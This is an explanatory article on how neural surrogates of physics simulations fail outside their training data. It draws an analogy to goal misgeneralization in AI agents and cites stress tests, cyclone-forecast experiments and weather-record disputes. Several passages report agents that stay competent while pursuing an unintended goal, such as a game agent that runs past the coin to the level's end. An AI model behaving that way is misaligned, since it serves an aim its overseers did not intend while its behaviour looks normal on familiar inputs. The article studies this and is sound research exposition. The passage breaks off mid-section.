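# What the extrapolation failures of neural surrogates in physics say about how learned goals generalize

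## What are neural surrogates and learned goals, and why compare them?

Neural surrogates are neural networks that stand in for physics simulations. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the function's outputs match a set of examples, which for a surrogate usually come from a conventional physics solver. A trained surrogate is far faster than the solver, but it is often badly wrong in conditions the training examples did not cover.

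AI safety researchers face a similar problem. A game-playing agent or a chatbot also learns its behaviour from a limited range of situations, and people then use it in others, where nobody can look up in advance which aims and habits it will show. Surrogates are convenient for studying how networks extend what they have learned, because researchers can run the solver to get the right answer.

### The heat equation

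Take a metal rod one metre long with both ends in ice water. Write $u(x,t)$ for the temperature at position $x$ and time $t$. The heat equation is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how quickly heat spreads through the metal. In words, a point warms up when the metal just beside it is on average hotter than the point itself, and cools when it is colder. This is a partial differential equation (PDE), an equation that relates a quantity's rates of change in space and time.

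The equation alone has infinitely many solutions. To pick one, an engineer must also give the initial condition, which is the temperature profile $u(x,0)$ along the rod at the start, and the boundary conditions, which here keep both ends at 0 °C. Doubling the starting profile doubles the temperature everywhere at every later time. A starting profile in the shape of a sine wave with $n$ humps, $\sin(n\pi x)$, keeps its shape and shrinks by the factor $e^{-\alpha n^2\pi^2 t}$, so ten narrow humps fade at a hundred times the rate of one broad hump.

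A conventional solver cuts the rod into short segments and moves time forward in small steps. Shorter segments give more accurate answers but take more computation. In the simplest scheme, halving the segment length means cutting the time step to a quarter, so the work goes up eightfold. That hardly matters for a rod, but it matters a great deal for air flowing over a wing, because the flow needs a very fine grid and a designer wants to try many wings. Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, give airfoil design as a case that takes thousands of runs. On one fluid-flow problem, their network took 0.005 seconds and a standard solver took 2.2 seconds. Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar (2025), in *Fourier Neural Operators Explained*, put the typical speedup for networks of this kind between 100 and 1,000,000 times. Neither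 figure includes the time spent producing the training data and training the network, so a surrogate saves time overall only if it is used for many runs.

### Physics-informed networks and neural operators

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) learns the solution to one problem. It takes $x$ and $t$ as inputs and returns a temperature $\hat u(x,t)$. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, introduced the method. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. For the rod their loss becomes

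$$\frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i=1}^{N_u}\bigl|\hat u(x_i,t_i)-u_i\bigr|^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{j=1}^{N_f}\Bigl|\frac{\partial \hat u}{\partial t}(x_j,t_j)-\alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 \hat u}{\partial x^2}(x_j,t_j)\Bigr|^2 .$$

The first sum, the data loss, compares the network's output with known temperatures $u_i$ on the starting profile and at the two ends. The second sum, the equation-residual loss, penalises the network for violating the heat equation at interior points, where there is no temperature data. The computer can calculate the derivatives exactly because the network is a known formula.

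Raissi and colleagues tried this on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow whose solution develops a very steep front. With 100 data points and 10,000 interior points, they reached a relative L2 error (the size of the error divided by the size of the true solution) of 0.00067. Low error isn't guaranteed, though. With the same 100 data points, increasing the interior points from 2,000 to 4,000 raised the error from 0.066 to 0.27.

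A PINN has to be trained again for each new starting profile. A neural operator avoids this by learning a map from functions to functions. For the rod, it takes any starting profile and returns the temperature along the rod at some later time, or at all later times. It is trained on many pairs of profiles and solutions, usually from a solver. *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) combines the two approaches by adding an equation-residual loss to a neural operator's training.

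The Fourier neural operator (FNO) works on waves. It first turns the single temperature at each point into several numbers, or channels, and then applies a stack of Fourier layers. Each layer splits its input $v$ into waves of different frequencies with a Fourier transform $\mathcal F$, discards all but the lowest frequencies, multiplies the channels of each remaining wave by a learned matrix $R$, and transforms back. It adds a learned linear map $W$ that acts on each point separately, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$:

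$$v_{\text{next}} = \sigma\bigl(Wv + \mathcal F^{-1}(R\cdot\mathcal F v)\bigr).$$

A last step turns the channels back into a temperature. The FNO's designers found that twelve frequencies per dimension were enough for all their tasks. High frequencies can come back only indirectly, through $W$ and $\sigma$. The design suits the heat equation unusually well because, if the rod were a closed ring, solving the equation exactly would also mean multiplying each wave by a fixed number.

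An FNO can run on a finer grid than its training data because $R$ acts on waves, not grid points. Duruisseaux and colleagues count this among its main advantages, but the extra detail may be wrong. *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* (2026) gives an impossibility result and shows FNOs failing in ways consistent with it, including on Burgers' equation without viscosity. The search was only for failures, and the paper cites many earlier successes.

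*DeepONet* (2019) introduced the DeepONet, which splits the job between two networks. The branch network takes the starting profile as a list of temperatures at fixed sensor positions and returns numbers $b_1,\dots,b_N$. The trunk network takes the position and time of interest, $y=(x,t)$, and returns numbers $t_1(y),\dots,t_N(y)$. The predicted temperature is $\sum_k b_k\,t_k(y)$. *A Mathematical Guide to Operator Learning* (2023) describes the trunk as learning a set of basic shapes and the branch as learning how much of each to use. Every output is therefore a mixture of the same $N$ shapes, which is central to the analysis in *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026). If no mixture of the learned shapes has ten narrow humps, the network can't output a profile that does, whatever starting profile it is given.

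### Inside and outside the training data

Suppose the training profiles for a rod surrogate are random mixtures of the first five sine shapes, scaled so that no point starts more than 100 degrees from zero. The training distribution is the probability distribution these profiles are drawn from. Its support is the set of inputs it can produce, here all mixtures of the five shapes within the 100-degree limit. The surrogate interpolates when it is given a new profile inside the support, even if no training profile matched it exactly, and extrapolates when it is given one outside. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines the extrapolation error as the average loss on inputs from outside the support.

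"Out of distribution" is a looser term that covers any inputs from a different distribution, whether or not they lie within the support. A batch of test profiles that all peak between 95 and 100 degrees is out of distribution for the rod surrogate, yet each profile lies within the support. The difference matters for error guarantees. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, point out that the usual guarantees bound the error on new data by the error on the old data plus a distance between the two distributions, so they are of little use when that distance is large. For one class of very smooth functions, they prove a bound that depends only on the support of the new distribution.

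An input can fall outside the support in many ways. A profile that reaches 300 degrees may be too large, while a gentle profile with ten humps may have a new shape even though all its temperatures appeared in training. *From Theory to Application* (Jha, 2025) found that three types of neural operator were accurate on inputs from the training distribution but made large errors on inputs with larger magnitudes or higher frequencies. Engineers usually describe the boundary of the support by a physical parameter. In *DeepM&Mnet for hypersonics* (2020), for example, the networks trained on flows between Mach 8 and Mach 10, so any speed outside that range was extrapolation.

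The training data stop at 100 degrees, so they don't determine what the surrogate returns at 300. They fit the true function, which keeps scaling with the input, but they fit equally well a function that scales up to 100 degrees and then levels off. The surrogate's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method select one function over another that fits the training data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave a similar definition in 1980. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts his proof that a learner without any such bias cannot do better than memorising its examples.

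Some biases are hard limits on what a network can represent, such as the fixed set of shapes in a DeepONet. Others, such as the residual term in a PINN, only make training favor some functions over others. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls the second kind soft inductive biases.

A bias can help a surrogate extrapolate in one direction but not in another. A very restricted surrogate might multiply each sine shape by one learned number. After training on five shapes, it would be correct for those shapes at 300 degrees or 3,000, because scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. It would fail on a profile with ten humps, because no training example changed the multiplier for that shape from its initial value.

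### Learned goals and propensities

Many AI agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. Designers use the reward to express what they want, but the trained agent chooses its actions with a network that takes in observations, not the reward. The agent's learned goal is the outcome that its behaviour steers toward across situations, which may differ from the outcome the designers had in mind.

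*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail in a new situation. It may stop behaving sensibly, for example by walking into obstacles or getting stuck. Or it may stay competent but pursue the wrong thing, like the paper's video-game agent that ran skilfully to the end of the level and ignored the coin it was supposed to collect. Langosco, Koch and colleagues call the second failure goal misgeneralization. Their formal test compares how well the agent's behaviour is explained by the pursuit of some reward and by an arbitrary rule with no aim. If the reward explanation fits better and the agent still scores badly on the intended reward, the goal has misgeneralized. The test uses only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the network contains a stored description of its goal. They think this failure may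 be the more dangerous one, because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

Suppose a surrogate predicts how heat spreads through a metal rod, and its inputs include the rod's length and material. In the training data, every long rod is copper and every short rod is steel. The network may come to rely on length alone to distinguish the two metals, which works perfectly in training. Given a long steel rod, it would then return a correct solution of the heat equation for copper. Copper conducts heat much faster than steel, so the prediction would be wrong, but the output would look normal.

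A propensity is a stable tendency of a model to behave in a certain way, such as flattering users or taking risks, and it doesn't always amount to a goal. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) informally distinguish what a system tends to do, its propensity, from what it can do, its capability. Their battery covers 28 propensities, from risk aversion to the need for power, most of them borrowed from human psychology. They leave open whether some of the finer human distinctions apply to AI systems.

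More capability never hurts, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate this with a choice between \$10 for certain, \$30 with probability 50%, and \$500 with probability 1%. On average these are worth \$10, \$15 and \$5. A reckless model takes the long shot and an overcautious one takes the sure \$10, and both lose money although either could do the arithmetic. The authors model the chance of success as

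$$P = A\,\sigma\bigl(a(\theta-b_l)\bigr)\,\sigma\bigl(a(b_u-\theta)\bigr),$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the propensity, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the ends of the acceptable band, $a$ sets how sharply success drops off at those ends, $A$ scales the peak to 1, and $\sigma$ is now the logistic curve, which climbs from 0 to 1. Values of $\theta$ that they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. That is some evidence that propensities are real properties of a model, although the researchers had induced these ones by prompting and not by training.

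### What the two have in common

A surrogate and a trained agent are both functions selected because they did well on a limited set of inputs. The surrogate matched the solver on the training profiles, and the agent earned reward in the training environments. People also use these functions on inputs outside that set, where the training data do not directly determine the output. There, the output depends on the inductive bias of the network and the training method. The hypothesis is that regularities in how surrogates extend beyond their training data will also appear in how learned goals and propensities extend beyond theirs.

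Extrapolation failures are easy to study in physics surrogates. A researcher can run the solver at 300 degrees, measure the surrogate's error to several decimal places, then change the architecture or the training profiles and measure again. Learned goals are much harder to identify. Even in a simple video game, Langosco and colleagues had to guess what their agent was pursuing, because "move right" and "move to the tall wall" both explained its behaviour. It took further experiments to favour the first.

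This argument by analogy might be a poor one. No theorem shows that a result about temperature profiles applies to a chatbot's tendency to flatter. A surrogate also learns from correct answers, whereas an agent learns from the results of its own actions. Langosco and colleagues warn that when a system learns from correct answers, it is hard to tell whether it failed because it lacked skill or because it had the wrong aim. The copper rod is a clear case only because we are told which mistake the network made. So a pattern in surrogates gives at most a prediction about agents, which researchers then have to test on agents.

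## How well do neural surrogates perform outside their training data?

Papers that introduce a new surrogate usually report its error on fresh inputs from the training distribution. That figure is of limited use to an engineer whose problem differs from the training data. In *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, Shikhman (2026) trained 750 networks and tested them under conditions deliberately changed from those in training.

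### Stress tests on five equations

The networks cover three architectures and five equations, with 50 copies of each combination trained from different random seeds. Besides the FNO and a DeepONet-style network, Shikhman used a convolutional neural operator (CNO), which passes small learned filters over the grid at several scales and so builds its answer from local neighbourhoods. The equations are:

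- Poisson's equation, which gives the steady temperature of a heated body
- the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow
- the nonlinear Schrödinger equation, for waves whose strength affects how they travel
- the Black–Scholes equation for the price of a financial option
- the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos, in which tiny differences between two starting states grow rapidly

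After training, Shikhman changed the problem in up to five ways. A parameter shift moves a physical constant, such as a fluid's viscosity, beyond its training range. A boundary shift introduces a new kind of condition at the edges or, for an option, a new rule for its payoff at expiry. A resolution shift uses a finer or coarser grid. A long rollout feeds a one-step predictor its own output for more steps than in training. A perturbation adds small errors to the input.

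The degradation factor compares each network with itself:

$$D = \frac{E_{\text{stress}}}{E_{\text{base}}}.$$

Here $E_{\text{base}}$ is the relative L2 error on ordinary test inputs, and $E_{\text{stress}}$ is the worst error among the tests for one kind of shift. A factor of 1 means that the change did no harm. These are some of the averages over 50 copies:

| Equation and shift | FNO | DeepONet | CNO |
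|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, resolution | 18.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Poisson, perturbed input | 11.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Schrödinger, stronger nonlinearity | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Schrödinger, resolution | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Navier–Stokes, lower viscosity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Navier–Stokes, long rollout | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Black–Scholes, new payoff | 6.3 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, long rollout | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

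The FNO had the lowest ordinary test error on all five equations. On Poisson's equation it was also the most fragile, while the CNO's error, the highest on the ordinary test, barely changed. On Black–Scholes, the DeepONet had the highest ordinary test error but handled new payoffs best. Anyone choosing by ordinary test error would have picked the FNO every time, without learning which changes it could withstand.

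Part of this pattern comes from how the factor is calculated. It divides by the ordinary error, so the same increase in error gives a more accurate network a larger factor, and an FNO whose error has grown eighteenfold could in principle still be more accurate than the CNO. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because the FNO also had the lowest ordinary error on the Schrödinger equation, where a change of resolution barely affected its error while the CNO's more than doubled.

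Shikhman suggests that the results for Poisson's equation arise because solving it smooths out fine detail. Ordinary tests therefore depend mostly on broad shapes, which suit the FNO, while the perturbed and rescaled inputs test the local response, which suits the CNO's filters. Shikhman says this interpretation fits the measurements but does not prove the cause. The training sets had only 128 to 512 examples, so the exact factors might not carry over to larger surrogates.

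Trained copies of the same network could differ a great deal. On the new option payoffs, the CNO's factor averaged 12.2 across the 50 copies, with a standard deviation of 7.8, so a result from one copy would have been a poor guide to the others.

### How large the errors get

Degradation factors leave out how bad the answers are in absolute terms. Jha reports errors directly, for a DeepONet, an FNO and a PCANet, a network that compresses the input and output fields into a few numbers each and learns the map between them. In the Poisson test the input is a map of how well each point of a plate conducts heat. Jha generated these maps as

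$$m(x) = \alpha\, e^{w(x)} + \beta,$$

where $w$ is a smooth random field. The training maps used $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$. A mild shift set $\beta$ to 1, which adds the same amount of conductivity everywhere, and a stronger one also doubled $\alpha$.

On ordinary test maps the three networks had average errors between 0.6% and 1.3%. The mild shift raised them to between 14% and 34%, and the stronger shift to between 136% and 203%. A surrogate that returned zero everywhere would have an error of 100%, so after the stronger shift all three networks did worse on average than predicting zero. The physics behind the shift is simple. If the conductivity doubles everywhere while the heat source stays the same and the edges stay at zero, every temperature halves. The networks fitted their training maps to within about 1% but did not learn that rule in a form that held outside them.

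The networks did less badly on elasticity problems, in which they predict how a material deforms. Errors rose from a few hundredths of a percent or less to between 13% and 25%, and then to between 53% and 96%. The rankings don't fully match Shikhman's. The FNO was the most accurate network on Poisson's equation both before and after the shifts, but it became the least accurate on linear elasticity. So it isn't safe to assume that FNOs are generally accurate but fragile, either.

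These test maps are out of distribution but still within the support of the training distribution. The random field $w$ can in principle take any value, so the training distribution gives a tiny probability to maps like the shifted ones. In practice, no training example came near them. The region the training examples cover is what matters for a network, and it can be much smaller than the formal support.

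In a milder case from robotics, Frieden, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots*, trained surrogates on 80,000 designs for flexible robot arms that bend when tendons pull on them. They then tested the surrogates on designs whose length, stiffness, tendon tension and other parameters exceeded the training range by up to 20%. Accuracy improved in the first 5% beyond the range, in some cases from about 90% to 97%. This happened because larger parameter values can make the backbone stiffer, so the arm moves less and its shape is easier to predict.

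The errors grew at greater distances from the training data, and the ranking changed again. The network that was most accurate within the training range, a DeepONet that predicts the backbone's position and orientation, deteriorated fastest and was the worst of the four for a time. A plainer DeepONet's errors levelled off, and it ended as the most accurate. The early improvement is a reason to read such curves with caution, because moving away from the training data also changes how hard the problem is.

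### Why small errors grow in a rollout

Every architecture Shikhman tested got worse when predicting fluid flow over many steps. A short derivation shows how this can happen even if each step is accurate.

Let $\Phi$ be the true rule that takes the state of the system one step forward, and $\hat\Phi$ the learned one. Both start from the same state $u_0$. After $j$ steps the true state is $u_j$, the predicted state is $\hat u_j$, and the error $e_j$ is the distance between them. Suppose that one learned step is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that feeding $\hat\Phi$ two different states never multiplies the distance between them by more than $L$. The next error then has two sources, the old error passed through the network and the new mistake:

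$$e_{j+1} \le \|\hat\Phi(\hat u_j)-\hat\Phi(u_j)\| + \|\hat\Phi(u_j)-\Phi(u_j)\| \le L\,e_j + \varepsilon .$$

Since $e_0=0$, the first error is at most $\varepsilon$, the next at most $\varepsilon(1+L)$, and after $m$ steps

$$e_m \le \varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{m-1}).$$

If $L=0.9$, each step shrinks earlier errors, so a one-step error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gives a bound of about 0.1 after 50 steps. The bound never exceeds 0.1, however long the rollout. If $L=1$, the errors add up and the bound after 50 steps is 0.5. If $L=1.1$, it is about 11.6. In a system whose states have a size of about 1, that would allow an error more than ten times the size of the states.

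This is an upper bound, and a real surrogate may stay well below it because its errors can partly cancel. Designers cannot always avoid the problem by forcing $L$ below 1, because in a chaotic system the true rule drives nearby states apart, and an accurate network has to do the same.

The bound assumes that the one-step error stays below $\varepsilon$ at every state the argument uses, so it covers a rollout only while both the true and the predicted states remain in the region where that holds. A rollout can begin as interpolation and become extrapolation when the surrogate's own errors carry it to states unlike any in the training data. The measured one-step accuracy no longer applies there.

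On the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the FNO had the best ordinary accuracy but degraded the most during rollout, while the DeepONet's error didn't grow at all relative to its baseline. A model's accuracy over one step evidently doesn't determine its stability over many steps.

### Weather models without strong cyclones

AI weather models are the most heavily tested surrogates outside the laboratory. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics model. They typically predict the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead and make longer forecasts by rollout. Researchers disagree about whether they can forecast weather more extreme than anything in ERA5.

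Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest experiment, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained 25 copies of the weather model FourCastNet, varying the training data. Five copies learned from all the data for 1979–2015. For another five, the researchers removed every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, roughly those with a cyclone of Category 3 or stronger. This removed a quarter of the data, so for a control group they removed a quarter at random but kept the strong cyclones. For the last two groups, they removed the strong cyclones of only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific.

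All the copies then forecast 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest class. In such storms the pressure drops below 970 hectopascals. The copies trained on the full or randomly thinned data forecast the intensification fairly well but somewhat underestimated it. In forecasts by the copies trained without strong cyclones, intensification slowed as a storm approached the edge of their training range, and the pressure barely went below 980. When these copies started from a storm that was already stronger than any in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken. A few of their forecasts reached 970, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

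These failures are hard to spot from the output. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the copies trained without strong cyclones forecast a believable moderate storm, with no sign of an error. They also matched the other copies on global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, so tests on familiar weather would not have revealed the difference. If learned goals generalize in a similar way, two agents could behave the same in every familiar situation but differently in a new one.

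The copies trained without cyclones from only one basin did much better. They forecast intensification for all the tested storms in that basin and often predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. Examples of the same kind of storm in other places helped, but examples of low pressure alone did not. The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many mid-latitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, which draw their energy from a different process.

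### Extrapolation or translocation?

In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km across. The wettest 12 hours there in the training data had 33 mm. Yet two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing and location right but forecast less than 33 mm.

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can succeed at such a forecast. In extrapolation, the model learns from weaker storms around Dubai and extends the pattern to stronger ones. This use of "extrapolation" is narrower than prediction outside the support. In translocation, the model learns from equally strong or stronger storms of the same kind elsewhere and applies what it learned to Dubai. The paper calls an event a regional gray swan if it is unprecedented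 locally but the training data include equally strong events of the same kind elsewhere, and a global gray swan if the training data include none anywhere.

Dubai's storm was a regional gray swan. Winds and humidity had each reached similar levels there before, but never together, and the resulting flow of moisture was new to the area. The training data held many storms between 20 and 50 degrees north with the same structure and as much rain. The researchers measured how far away inputs could be and still affect the models' rainfall forecast for Dubai, and they fine-tuned existing models on altered data. They found support for translocation and no evidence of extrapolation. Full proof would require training GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms, which they judged too expensive. The FourCastNet experiment did this for cyclones, and its results also favor translocation over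 extrapolation.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Local weather records provide a broader test than single storms. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, with the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records would be broken and by how much, and their errors were larger for records broken by wider margins. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign of a structural limit on extrapolation.

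Several groups have since objected that the comparison was unfair. The three AI models each give a single forecast, and training for low squared error pushes it toward the average of all the possible outcomes. If tomorrow will be either 38 or 44 °C with equal probability, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 41. When it is scored only on days that reached 44, this ideal forecast looks three degrees too cold. The apparent shortfall grows as the selected days get more extreme, whether or not the model can extrapolate. ECMWF's physics run simulates one possible course of the weather rather than an average, so it will sometimes reach 44.

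An ensemble avoids the problem by producing many forecasts, so a researcher can measure how much probability they give to a record. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, did this for heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the observed records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for the two AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so many of its misses came from forecasts that were too similar to one another. The AI ensembles still did better than the corrected version on scores that also penalise false alarms.

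In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles further past the old records. They scored only the part of the forecast beyond a threshold, which they moved outward in steps of local year-to-year variability. For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles' error was 18–34% lower than the physics ensemble's at the old record and 55–62% lower two standard deviations beyond it. Taken at face value, these results show the AI ensembles' advantage growing outside the training range rather than collapsing.

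However, only 28 observations of heat lay that far beyond the old records, and most of the improvement came from cases in which no such heat occurred. The physics ensemble had forecast such extremes about eight times too often. On the 28 real events, the whole forecast from WeatherNext 2, one of the leading AI ensembles, scored 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. The results for cold are better evidence of skill. On 203 observations equally far beyond the old records, WeatherNext 2's error in the tail was about half that of the physics ensemble. Results for wind were mixed, and several temperature rankings changed when the researchers scored the forecasts against ECMWF's own analysis instead of ERA5.

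The scoring method probably accounts for much of the original disagreement. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the AI and physics models carry similar amounts of information about extremes, and that rankings differ mainly because each score penalizes different biases. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same recalibration to all the single-forecast models and finds that GraphCast and FuXi are the most informative in most settings, including at record thresholds. This result makes Zhang and colleagues' structural limit hard to defend as a general claim, but it doesn't show that the models extrapolate. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a heat record in one place may resemble weather from somewhere else in the training data.

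The newest cyclone tests should be read with the same caution. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) covered 178 cyclones. One AI ensemble, FGN, forecast storm paths better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that qualified for that comparison in 2025. FGN's peak winds were too weak, but the link between stronger winds and lower pressure was almost as close as in ECMWF's analysis of the real atmosphere (rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.88). These models trained on data that included strong cyclones, so the results don't conflict with the FourCastNet experiment.

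The training data may also be part of why predicted winds are too weak, because ERA5 itself underestimates cyclone winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that also learned from a database of historical cyclones. It predicts intensity, path and size with an advantage of a day or more over the leading operational models. Better training examples seem to have produced much of the improvement that one might have expected from better extrapolation.

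Forecasting a storm that is already forming is also easier than estimating how often such storms occur. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trained a surrogate on 100 years of output from a simplified climate model and compared it with 50,000 simulated years. The surrogate misjudged the frequency of heat waves, even those that occur about once a decade, which must have appeared in its training data several times. The magnitudes it predicted were not useful either, but it was good at identifying which runs of the climate model were heading for extreme heat. When the researchers used it only for that, 400 runs were enough to estimate the frequency of events as rare as once in 50,000 years.

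### How many successes are real extrapolation?

Materials scientists have run into the same difficulty with the label "out of distribution". In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024), Kangming Li and colleagues ran more than 700 tests in which the test materials had a chemistry or crystal symmetry that was absent from the training data. Even fairly simple models did well on most of the tests. But when the researchers compared the materials by the features the models use, they found that most of the test materials lay in regions the training data covered well, so most of the tests actually measured interpolation. On materials outside those regions, the models performed poorly, and more training data helped little or even hurt.

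Many of the successes above seem to involve cases that were easier to predict or had precedents in the training data. The robot arms just beyond the training range were easier to predict than those inside it. Dubai's rain had precedents in other places, and local temperature records may have them too. In the one experiment that deliberately removed all the precedents, FourCastNet clearly failed. That experiment tested only one fairly old model on one kind of storm, so newer models may extrapolate better, but none of the weather studies shows that they do.

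For learned goals, this suggests asking whether training included a situation with the same structure as the new one, even if it looked different. That will be harder to determine than for storms, which meteorologists can match by pressure, wind and moisture, because no comparable list of variables exists for the situations in which an agent might pursue the wrong goal.

Shikhman's fluid-flow tests include one success outside the training range. Lowering the viscosity below the training values raised the errors of all three architectures by only 3% to 6%. The networks receive the viscosity as an input, so they may have learned how it affects the flow. But the change in viscosity may also have hardly altered the flow over the short period they had to predict, in which case a network that ignored viscosity would have scored just as well.

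## Why does fitting the training data not settle what happens elsewhere?

Two networks that treat viscosity differently could have scored the same on Shikhman's test. Likewise, in every training run, there are networks that would get the same loss but behave differently on other inputs, because the loss measures a network only on inputs that training can produce.

### How different functions tie

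Write $a$ for an input, such as a starting profile, $u(a)$ for the solver's answer and $\hat u(a)$ for the surrogate's. Training tries to make the average error over the training distribution $\mu$ as small as possible:

$$L(\hat u)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu}\,\|\hat u(a)-u(a)\|^2 .$$

Let $h$ be any function that returns zero for every input in the support of $\mu$. On those inputs $\hat u + h$ equals $\hat u$, so $L(\hat u+h)=L(\hat u)$. Outside the support, $h$ can take any values, so if one function fits the training data perfectly, infinitely many others do too.

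For the rod surrogate, $h$ might add one degree everywhere for each degree by which the starting peak exceeds the training limit of 100. The surrogate's prediction for a profile that peaks at 300 would then be 200 degrees too hot, and no training example could reveal the mistake. This is called non-identifiability, meaning that several functions fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere. It can affect agents too. Langosco and colleagues' agent, which ran past the coin in the video game CoinRun, had trained on levels where the coin was always at the end, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" had earned the same reward.

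A bigger network, longer training or more examples from the same distribution can all improve the fit inside the support, but they don't constrain $h$ any further. The network's inductive bias determines which of the equally well-fitting functions it learns.

### An experiment with boundary conditions

In *One Operator to Rule Them All?*, Shikhman (2026) applied this argument to boundary conditions and tested it on Poisson's equation for the steady temperature of a heated square plate. The boundary data fix the temperature along the left and bottom edges, and how steeply it changes across the right and top edges.

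Shikhman drew the boundary data from two distributions of smooth random waves. In the centred distribution, the edge temperatures and slopes vary around zero. In the shifted distribution, the edge temperatures vary by the same amount but around 0.6, and the slopes vary somewhat more and around 0.2. The equation, the grid and the distribution of heat sources stayed the same. Two FNOs, one for each distribution, received both the heat source and the boundary data. A third FNO trained on the centred distribution without seeing the boundary data. These were their relative L2 errors:

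| Network | Centred test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on centred data | 0.078 | 0.489 |
| Trained on shifted data | 0.601 | 0.102 |
| No boundary data | 0.999 | 1.001 |

Each of the first two networks made errors about six times as large on the other's distribution as on its own. Both had trained smoothly to a low error, so a failure to fit the training data can't explain the increase.

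The third network failed everywhere for a different reason. Like the single-forecast weather models, it learned to predict the average of the possible answers. For one fixed heat source, Shikhman averaged the solutions over many boundary conditions, and the network's output closely matched that average, which isn't the solution for any particular test case. The error near 1 also shows that the heat source contributed very little to these solutions, so the change of distribution affected the boundary data, which determined almost everything.

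Shikhman also changed the boundary data gradually, and the error grew smoothly as the edge temperatures moved up or down. It also rose steadily as the waves along the edges became finer than those in training. The training loss did not rule out sudden jumps, so the smooth growth must come from something else, such as the network's inductive bias.

The exact numbers deserve some caution. Shikhman trained every network with a single random seed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the errors would vary between copies. It also can't directly show that networks can fit the training data equally well and then disagree elsewhere, because that takes several networks per condition. The reference solutions were probably inexact too, because they came from Jacobi's method, which improves a guess step by step, with only 220 steps for the training data and 320 for the tests. On a 64 × 64 grid, that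 many steps remove less than a tenth of the smoothest part of the error in the initial guess.

### Two valleys

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, studied models that learn a system's law of motion from recorded trajectories. Their main example is the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys and a hump between them. If $x$ is the ball's position and $y$ its velocity, the law is

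$$\dot x = y,\qquad \dot y = -\tfrac12\,y + x - \tfrac1{10}\,x^3 ,$$

where a dot means the rate of change in time. The ball can come to rest at the bottom of either valley, at $x\approx -3.16$ or $x\approx 3.16$.

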